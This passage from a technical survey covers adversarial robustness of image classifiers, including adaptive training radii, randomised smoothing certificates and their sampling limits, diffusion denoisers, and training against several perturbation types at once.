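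Addepalli and colleagues also suspect that the perturbation size needed to change what a picture shows depends largely on its contrast. In their examples, low-contrast pictures came to show another class at 16/255, while high-contrast pictures stayed recognisable even at 24/255. OA-AT's advantage over AWP was also larger on high-contrast pictures. If the perturbation size that pictures can withstand varies this much, a single training radius for the whole dataset will be too large for some pictures and needlessly small for others.

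### A radius for each picture

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, gave each training picture its own radius $\varepsilon_i$. After about ten epochs at a common radius, the method updates $\varepsilon_i$ once per epoch:

- If PGD fails to fool the network at $\varepsilon_i + \gamma$, the radius grows by a small step $\gamma$.
- If PGD succeeds there but fails at $\varepsilon_i$, the radius stays the same.
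- If PGD succeeds at both, the radius shrinks by $\gamma$.

The method then averages the result with the previous radius to smooth the changes. If the network misclassifies an image without any attack, the method uses the unperturbed image in the loss.

On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 83.20% to 87.26% but lowered its accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255 from 42.36% to 41.16%. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues compared it with training at a fixed 16/255, using ResNet-50. The attack had to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any mistake, so the ImageNet accuracies under attack are higher than usual.

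| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 16/255 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| A radius for each picture | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

Individual radii gained nearly 12 points on clean photographs and lost 13 at 16/255, with the curves crossing between 8/255 and 12/255.

Balaji and colleagues justify the method by arguing that balls of radius 8/255 around CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes overlap. They say a network robust on the whole ball around a certain bird would have to misclassify nearby deer at test time. Measurements by Yang and colleagues contradict this for the actual test set, where every picture is at least 0.220 (56/255) from any training picture of another class. The ball may contain deer-like pictures that nobody has photographed, but those cannot directly lower the measured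 clean accuracy.

The update rule shrinks a picture's radius whenever PGD can fool the network on it, whether the picture looks clear or ambiguous to a person. Balaji and colleagues found that many pictures with small radii looked ambiguous, but they judged this by eye.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, use the same radius for every image but stop each attack early. Their Friendly Adversarial Training runs PGD until the network mislabels the image, then allows up to three more steps. An image near the decision boundary therefore moves only a short way, while one that is harder to attack may move the full radius. They wanted to avoid what they call cross-over mixture, in which attacked images of one class end up among those of another. They observed this mixing in the later layers of a small CIFAR-10 network under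 full PGD, and much less of it when the attack stopped early.

A ResNet-18 trained with ordinary adversarial training lost robustness sharply once the training radius exceeded about 0.06 (15/255). Early stopping allowed larger radii. On WideResNet-32-10, raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 increased accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255 from 45.31% to 49.56% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.34% to 87.00%.

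Addepalli and colleagues, who tested ResNet-18 with stronger attacks, did not find the gain at 8/255. In their tests, the same change in radius lowered AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 from 48.14% to 47.34% and clean accuracy from 84.36% to 75.27%, but raised accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 from 15.18% to 22.93%. At 16/255, early stopping still kept ten points more clean accuracy than ordinary PGD training.

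### A radius for each class

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, also vary the radius, but to make the network more robust on rare classes. When a few classes supply most of the training pictures, a network tends to favour them and is less robust on the rare ones. Training the rare classes at a larger radius pushes the decision boundary away from them and towards the common ones.

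Let $P(y)$ be the share of training pictures in class $y$, and $K_y$ the number of times more frequent the commonest class is. The method, RobustLT, sets

$$\varepsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon + \alpha\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}.$$

The average radius over all training pictures remains $\varepsilon$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the radius varies between classes. Suppose there are ten classes, each smaller than the one before by a constant factor, and the largest has 50 times as many pictures as the smallest. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the most common class trains at a radius of 4/255 and the least common at about 16/255. RobustLT also raises all the radii gradually from zero during the first part of training.

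Zhang, Guo and colleagues added it to six existing methods on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, with that ratio set to 50. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.1 to 2.9 points in all six cases. The best result rose from 34.57% to 37.49%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. Robustness fell when $\alpha$ was too large, which they attribute to the radii leaving the range where their theory predicts a benefit.

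The formula depends only on how many pictures a class has, not on how easily a person would mistake them for something else. In the ten-class example, the rarest class is trained at the radius where Addepalli and colleagues found that some perturbations already change what a CIFAR-10 picture shows. A rare class of low-contrast pictures could therefore get too large a radius.

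## Randomised smoothing and the largest radius it can certify

Interval bounds and their successors track every unit of a network, so they work best on fairly small networks trained for certification. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's predictions. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used it to certify a 50-layer network on full-size ImageNet photographs, at a time when no other kind of certificate worked at that scale. The certificate covers l2 perturbations, and the radius it certifies depends on a noise level the user chooses.

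### A majority vote over noisy copies

The method starts with any classifier $f$, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds random noise $\eta$ to the picture and returns the answer that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Randomised smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, it has an l2 length of about 0.5 × 55.4 ≈ 28, while the certified radii are below 2. An ordinary network classifies such noisy images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with noise of the same $\sigma$.

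Suppose the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, and $p$ is above one half. Then $g$ gives the same answer under every perturbation with an l2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a class that wins 90% of the votes has a certified radius of 0.64, and one that wins 99% has a radius of 1.16.

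To prove this, Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier with a given $p$ would suffer most from a perturbation $\delta$. It turns out to be one whose decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to $\delta$. In that direction the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian, so the plane must lie $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the picture. Moving the picture towards the plane by $\|\delta\|$ leaves the winning class with the share

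$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < R$. Any other base classifier with the same $p$ does at least as well. No larger radius is possible without further knowledge of $f$, because the flat boundary is a real possibility.

The two-pixel linear classifier used earlier has such a boundary. It gives the picture (0.6, 0.3) a score of 0.4, and its weight vector has length 2.24. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives the score a standard deviation of 0.224, so the score stays positive for $\Phi(0.4/0.224)$, or 96.3%, of the noisy copies. The certified radius is 0.1 × 1.79 = 0.179, which is exactly the distance from the picture to the boundary.

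*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a second proof, similar to the margin argument for Lipschitz networks. It shows that $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$. A useful Lipschitz constant is hard to find for most deep networks, but here it is known in advance because it depends only on the noise level $\sigma$.

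### Confidence and the ceiling on the radius

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies of each picture to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to count its votes. From the count they calculated a lower bound on $p$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, so one should expect at most about ten wrong certificates among 10,000 certified pictures. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29$\sigma$, instead of the 2.33$\sigma$ that $p = 0.99$ would give. The method abstains if the bound is one half or less.

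The most favourable result is that all $n$ copies agree. Even then, $p$ might be slightly below 1. If it were $\alpha^{1/n}$, a unanimous vote would still happen with probability $\alpha$, so the lower bound can't be higher than that. With $n$ = 100,000 and $\alpha$ = 0.001, it is 0.99993, and the radius is at most 3.81$\sigma$. More samples raise this ceiling very slowly:

| Noisy copies | Largest possible lower bound on $p$ | Largest certified radius |
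|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

Certified accuracies that Salman and colleagues list for the CIFAR-10 networks of Cohen and colleagues fit these limits.

| σ | Ceiling | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 81% | 59% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
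| 0.25 | 0.95 | 75% | 60% | 43% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 65% | 55% | 41% | 32% | 23% | 9% | 5% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 39% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% | 12% | 10% |

In every row, the first zero comes at the first tested radius above the ceiling. (The ceiling also exposes a slip in the paper by Cohen and colleagues, which credits $\sigma = 0.5$ with 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0. Salman and colleagues list that result under $\sigma = 1$.)

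These drops look like the MNIST cliff on a plot, but they come from the limited number of samples used for certification. On MNIST, attacks found real adversarial examples for most digits just past the training radius, whereas a smoothed classifier need not fail near the largest radius that can be certified. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label is robust at any radius, but 100,000 samples certify it only to 3.81$\sigma$. Drawing a million samples would move the drop outward without changing the classifier.

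### More noise for more reach

The table also shows that raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1 makes it possible to certify radii above 1 but lowers accuracy at radius zero from 75% to 47%. Accuracy falls because heavy noise hides details that the base classifier needs.

Past some point, more noise also reduces the certified radius. Suppose an image consists of a single number, 0, and its class covers the range from −1 to 1. At $\sigma = 0.5$, 95% of the noisy copies stay in the range and the radius is 0.85. At $\sigma = 1$, 68% stay and the radius is 0.48. At $\sigma = 1.5$, fewer than half stay, so the image has no certificate, although its true distance to the boundary is 1. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that the average certified radius in its experiments began to fall between $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$.

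### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Salman and colleagues added adversarial training to this method and called the result SmoothAdv. Their attack targets the vote instead of the base classifier. It looks for a perturbed picture $x'$ that maximises

$$-\log\, \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[F_y(x'+\eta)\big],$$

where $F_y$ is the probability that the base network gives the correct class. The attack averages this probability over between one and eight noisy copies before taking the logarithm. Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the logarithms instead, which made for a poor attack. The network then trains on noisy copies of the attacked picture. The certificate comes from the same sampling procedure as before, so it remains valid even if the training attack was weak.

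With the best settings for each radius, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 rose from 43% to 58%. On ImageNet it rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5, from 19% to 28% at 2.0, and from 9% to 17% at 3.5. Attacking the base classifier in the usual way during training gave noticeably worse certificates.

Salman and colleagues also varied the training radius. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.5. Training used six steps of an attack that searches for the closest adversarial example.

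| Training radius | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 65% | 55% | 41% | 32% | 23% | 9% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 56% | 45% | 36% | 29% | 14% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 55% | 46% | 38% | 31% | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 55% | 51% | 45% | 40% | 35% | 24% | 19% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 47% | 44% | 42% | 39% | 35% | 28% | 23% | 0% |

A larger training radius flattens the curve, lowering accuracy near radius zero and raising it at larger radii. The effect was much smaller when training used PGD with the same settings.

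None of these networks loses certified accuracy suddenly at its training radius. The one trained at 0.25 loses 9 points between 0 and 0.25, 11 between 0.25 and 0.5, and 9 between 0.5 and 0.75. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so true accuracy can't have collapsed there either. The only sudden drop is at 1.91, the largest radius the sampling can certify, and it is largest for the network trained at 2.0, which still had 23% certified accuracy at 1.75.

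### From l2 to l-infinity

An l-infinity cube of radius $\varepsilon$ fits inside an l2 ball of radius $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. An l2 certificate of radius $R$ therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of $R/\sqrt{d}$. On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity radius of 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or about 2.3/255. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, with 150,528 values, the same l2 radius guarantees only 0.33/255.

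With this conversion, smoothing can compete with deterministic methods at small radii. At 2/255, which requires an l2 radius of 0.435, the best network of Salman and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 68.2% and a clean accuracy of 86.2%. AD-CERT (2026), the best deterministic method at that radius among those compared earlier, had a certified accuracy of 65.08%. The comparison somewhat favours smoothing, because Salman and colleagues chose the best of all their networks, including some trained with extra images, and their guarantee is statistical.

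At 8/255 the order reverses, and deterministic networks certify more pictures than randomised smoothing. An l2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover this l-infinity radius. Salman and colleagues certified at most 25% of pictures at 1.75, while deterministic ReLU networks reach about 35% and SortNet 40%. In these CIFAR-10 results, converted l2 certificates do better only at the smaller radius, although *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes them as the state of the art for l-infinity.

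### Limits in high dimensions

A different kind of noise might suit the l-infinity norm better, but two papers from 2020 leave little room for it. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered a broad class of distributions that draw the noise for each pixel independently. For an lp norm with $p > 2$, they proved that the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as

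$$\frac{1}{d^{\,1/2 - 1/p}},$$

which for l-infinity is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Gaussian noise already achieves that rate. Noise drawn uniformly from an l1 or l-infinity ball does worse.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise distribution that certifies an l-infinity radius $\varepsilon$ for every base classifier must have a standard deviation on nearly every pixel that grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. With Gaussian noise and 100,000 samples, certifying a radius of 8/255 requires a $\sigma$ of at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on full-size ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is more than three times the range from black to white.

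Whether so much noise destroys a picture depends on how similar its neighbouring pixels are. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that large pictures tolerate more noise than small ones. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 photograph gives a 56 × 56 photograph with a quarter of the noise, so the larger photograph can tolerate four times the $\sigma$, which gives four times the l2 radius. But $\sqrt{d}$ is also four times as large, so the l-infinity radius stays the same. Higher resolution therefore doesn't have to reduce the l-infinity radius, but this argument offers no way to increase it.

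A third limit, for l2, is about 5$\sigma$ with Gaussian noise and does not shrink as the dimension $d$ grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates a 2021 theorem in which the largest l2 radius is $5/\sqrt{d}$ times roughly the length of the noise. Gaussian noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the dimension terms cancel. The resulting limit is somewhat above what 100,000 samples can certify.

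### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

Training a new classifier for every noise level takes a lot of compute and forgoes the accuracy of large pretrained networks. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) proposed placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of a pretrained classifier. The certificate still holds because the two networks together count as the base classifier.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps, and they train on noise of every strength. Carlini and colleagues picked the step whose noise matched $\sigma$ and used the model to estimate the clean picture in a single step. Running all the steps gave sharper pictures, but it also added false details that caused the classifier to make mistakes.

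On ImageNet, this method certified 71.1% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier methods. At a radius of 3.0, it certified 13.1%, compared with their 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the model fills in content from the wrong class. Part of the gap may also come from sampling, since they used only 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet photograph. Certifying a radius of 3$\sigma$ with 10,000 copies allows at most 3 wrong labels (0.03%), while 100,000 copies allow about 100 (0.1%). But the method also fell behind at the largest radius tested on CIFAR-10, where they used 100,000 copies.

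They also trained denoisers on restricted ranges of noise. The table gives the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 classifier on the denoised pictures.

| Noise in the denoiser's training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 only | 79.0% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| σ = 0.5 only | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
| σ = 1.0 only | 13.9% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| All three levels | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
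| Full range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

A denoiser trained at one noise level was nearly useless at half or double that level. This is unlike adversarial training, where training at a large radius also covers smaller perturbations. For a given $\sigma$, Gaussian noise in thousands of dimensions almost always has nearly the same length, so training at $\sigma = 0.5$ almost never includes noise as weak as $\sigma = 0.25$. At each of the three noise levels, a denoiser trained on all three beat one trained only on that level.

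Later work has tried to fix the weakness at large radii. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to detect denoised pictures that have lost their original content, and excludes them from fine-tuning. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) drops the separate denoiser. It trains one network to represent a picture in nearly the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tunes it to classify noisy pictures directly. On ImageNet, this improved certified accuracy over the method of Carlini and colleagues by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, with about 1/85 of the computation.

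### Average certified radius as a score

Many papers on randomised smoothing use average certified radius to rank methods. Each test image contributes its certified radius, or zero if the classifier gets it wrong. This average equals the area under the certified accuracy curve, so it doesn't require choosing a single test radius. But gains at one radius can offset losses at another.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should abandon this metric, mainly because $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ rises very steeply as $p$ approaches 1. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy picture adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Their example compares two classifiers on two equally common classes, with $\sigma = 1$. One classifier always answers with the same class, and the other is right on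 90% of the noisy copies of every picture.

| Noisy copies | Always the same class | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The better classifier changes with the number of samples, and above 200 it is always the useless one.

To test whether this bias had affected real methods, Sun and colleagues trained a network to exploit it. They discarded training pictures that the network often got wrong under noise, showed it the easiest ones more often, and applied adversarial attacks to the noise itself. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, the average radius rose from 0.562 for plain noise training to 0.760, just above the previous best of 0.757. Certified accuracy at radius 1.75 rose from 4.8% to 23.0%, while accuracy at radius zero fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. The published methods showed the same pattern, with gains at large radii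 and losses at small ones. The gains are real and matter to anyone who needs the larger radii, but the average radius alone does not show the losses.

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, or the distribution of $p$ over the test pictures. The distribution has the advantage of depending little on the number of samples if that number is large.

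### A noise level for each picture, and cheaper certificates

The best $\sigma$ varies greatly from image to image, so using a single value lowers certified accuracy at either small radii or large ones. Choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image is risky, because an attacker's perturbation might change the choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate remains valid as long as $\sigma$ is constant within the certified ball. The method guarantees this with a second smoothed classifier that predicts $\sigma$. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii, and the probability that the certificate fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities.

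On CIFAR-10, this improved certified accuracy over earlier methods with adjustable noise by a relative 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. It performed well at both small and large radii, which no single noise level had done, and increased test-time computation by about 60%.

The sampling is still slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for all 50,000 validation photographs at over 1,500 hours on a graphics card. It instead uses a network to predict the outcome of the vote and a calibration step to correct the predicted radii. Such calibration usually guarantees a success rate across pictures like those used for calibration, which is weaker than a guarantee for each picture. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation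 of the network around the picture. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times as fast.

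## From larger perturbations to other kinds of perturbation

An l2 certificate also implies an l-infinity certificate, but at a much smaller radius. Adversarial training provides no certificate, so experiments are needed to find out whether a network trained on l-infinity perturbations also resists other kinds. Training with a larger radius might help, because a network that resists larger perturbations of one kind may have learned more robust features.

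### Attacks the network never trained on

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with 32 attacks of five types. Three types limit the l-infinity, l2 or l1 norm of the perturbation, where the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values. The other two are elastic attacks, which warp the image by shifting its pixels, and JPEG attacks, which alter the frequency coefficients that store a compressed image. Robustness did not always transfer between types, and training on one type sometimes reduced robustness to others. For example, networks trained on elastic deformations of size 4 or more became less robust to all four other types.

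Whether robustness seems to transfer between types of perturbation depends on the sizes tested. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), a network trained on l2 perturbations appears to resist elastic attacks at small sizes but fails at large ones. A fair comparison therefore needs a range of sizes for each type. Sizes also aren't equivalent across types, so a size of 4 means something different for warping than for pixel noise.

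Kang and colleagues matched the sizes by difficulty. For each type, the smallest size is one that adversarial training can almost fully withstand, with accuracy within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network reaches on clean pictures. The largest either pushes an adversarially trained network below 25% or produces pictures that confuse people. Between these limits they doubled the size repeatedly, and recorded the best accuracy that any network trained on that type achieved at each size. They then kept the six sizes whose best accuracies came closest to those for l-infinity attacks. A network's score against attack type $A$ is

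$$100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{its accuracy at size } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy from training on } A \text{, at size } \varepsilon_k}.$$

A score of 50 means the network keeps half as much accuracy as networks trained against that attack. The last column below averages the scores for six perturbation types that none of these networks trained on: l1, elastic, JPEG, and adversarially optimised fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). Radii are in steps of the 0-to-255 scale.

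| Training | Clean accuracy | l-infinity score | l2 score | Mean score, six unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| l-infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| l2, 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
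| l2, 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| l2, 4800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
| l-infinity, 8, and l2, 2400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Training with a larger l-infinity radius also protects against other kinds of perturbation, but only up to a certain radius. The mean score triples between ordinary training and a radius of 4, then falls by a quarter between 8 and 32. Someone who tested only l-infinity attacks would see the network improve up to a radius of 16 and miss the decline against other perturbations.

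The drop in clean accuracy doesn't explain this decline. The network trained at an l2 radius of 4800 is less accurate on clean images than any of the l-infinity networks, yet it scores 50.5 on the unseen types. Training on l2 perturbations substantially improved robustness against every unseen type except fog, even warping and snow, which look nothing like l2 noise. Adding l-infinity attacks to the l2 training doubled the computation but hardly improved robustness.

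Even 50.7 is far below the scores of networks tested on the same attack they were trained on, which are above 80. Some methods raised scores a little without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised a ResNet-50's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly increased its clean accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion extra images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0.

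### A case where two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that robustness to one type of perturbation can rule out robustness to another. Their example has two equally likely classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and $d + 1$ input values. The first value, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other values gives very little information about $y$. It is drawn from a Gaussian with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$.

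With $d$ = 10,000, $\alpha$ = 3 and $p_0$ = 0.95, $\eta$ is 0.03. One classifier uses only the sign of $x_0$, and another adds up the 10,000 weak clues and takes the sign of the sum. The l-infinity attacker may change every value by up to $2\eta$ = 0.06, and the l1 attacker may make changes totaling up to 2.

| Classifier | No attack | l-infinity, 0.06 | l1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong clue | 95% | 95% | 0% |
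| Sign of the sum of weak clues | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The l-infinity attacker can hardly move the strong clue but can reverse the average of every weak one. The l1 attacker can use its whole budget to turn the strong clue from +1 to −1, but if it used that budget on the weak clues, it would only lower their sum from about 300 to 298.

The theorem shows that, with an l-infinity radius of $2\eta$ and an l1 radius of 2, any classifier for this data has an average error rate across the two attacks of at least one half, which is the error rate of always answering +1. The l-infinity attacker can take an input from class +1 and reverse the averages of the weak clues, while the l1 attacker can take an input from class −1 and flip the strong clue. The two results have the same distribution, so any classifier's error rates on them add up to at least 1. The same holds with the classes exchanged.

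A second theorem gives nearly the same result for l-infinity noise combined with small rotations and shifts. Moving a picture can hide the strong clue among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores every place the strong clue might be must rely on the weak clues, which l-infinity noise can reverse. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real pictures are much more complicated than this data, so the theorems do not prove that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

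### Training on several types at once

Tramèr and Boneh then looked for the conflict in real networks. Their "max" strategy runs an attack of each type on every training image and trains on the perturbed image with the highest loss, while their "avg" strategy trains on all the perturbed images. On MNIST, the l-infinity radius was 0.3, the l2 radius 2 and the l1 radius 10. On CIFAR-10, the l-infinity radius was 4/255 and the l1 radius about 7.8. Rotations went up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels.

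Networks trained on one type of perturbation failed badly on others. The MNIST network trained on l-infinity attacks was 91.1% accurate under those attacks, but 12.1% accurate under l1 and 11.3% under l2. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on l-infinity attacks was 71.0% accurate under those attacks and 16.4% under l1. But the network trained on l1 attacks was still 53.4% accurate under l-infinity attacks, so the conflict is less symmetrical on real photographs than in the theorem.

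Union accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under every type of attack. If the specialists are as robust as possible, union accuracy can't exceed the weakest specialist's accuracy under its own attack. The "max" strategy fell short of this limit in every case.

| Dataset and attacks | Weakest specialist | Union accuracy, "max" | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
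| MNIST, l-infinity, l1 and l2 | 71.8% | 52.4% | 19.4 |
| MNIST, l-infinity and rotation or shift | 91.4% | 83.8% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and l1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and rotation or shift | 71.0% | 65.7% | 5.3 |

Even union accuracy can overstate a defence's robustness, because an attacker may combine perturbation types on the same image. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker divide the budget between l-infinity noise and a rotation or shift, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Dividing it between l-infinity and l1 noise had a smaller effect, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear classifier, dividing the budget between l-infinity and l1 noise gives the attacker no advantage.

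The MNIST shortfall is by far the largest, and part of it comes from the training attack. The jointly trained networks learned the thresholds described earlier, which keep gradient attacks from finding the l1 and l2 weaknesses. Training therefore reached a low loss without making the networks robust.

### How much of the conflict comes from training

Maini, Wong and Kolter argue in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that earlier joint training had reached poor solutions. In the "max" strategy, each attack searches its own region independently. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), runs a single attack that tries one l-infinity, one l2 and one l1 move at every step and keeps whichever raises the loss most.

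On MNIST, with the same radii as before, MSD reached 58.4% union accuracy, compared with 42.1% for "max" and 34.9% for "avg". On CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03, 0.5 and 12, MSD reached 47.0%, compared with 34.9% for "max" and 40.6% for "avg". The CIFAR-10 network trained with MSD had 48.0% accuracy under l-infinity attacks, 2.7 points less than the l-infinity specialist, and was slightly more robust to l2 attacks than the l2 specialist.

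The gain on MNIST is less clear than it looks, because Tramèr and Boneh had reached 52.4% with "max" at those radii. The ten-point difference between the two runs of "max" supports the claim that the method is hard to tune, though the runs were also tested with different attacks. In a wide search over training settings, only about 10% of the "max" networks exceeded 40% union accuracy, while about 40% of the MSD networks exceeded 50%.

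Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, took a network already robust to l-infinity attacks and trained it for just three more epochs on several types of attack. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Further training | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
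| "Avg" | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% |
| "Max" | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

From this starting point, the choice of method hardly matters. The 12-point gap between "max" and MSD on CIFAR-10 shrinks to 0.4, less than the variation between repeated runs. This suggests that much of the earlier trouble was in optimisation, as it was with large training radii, which worked once training had a warm start. But l-infinity and l1 robustness still conflict somewhat, since every method lost three to five points of accuracy under l-infinity while gaining about forty under l1.

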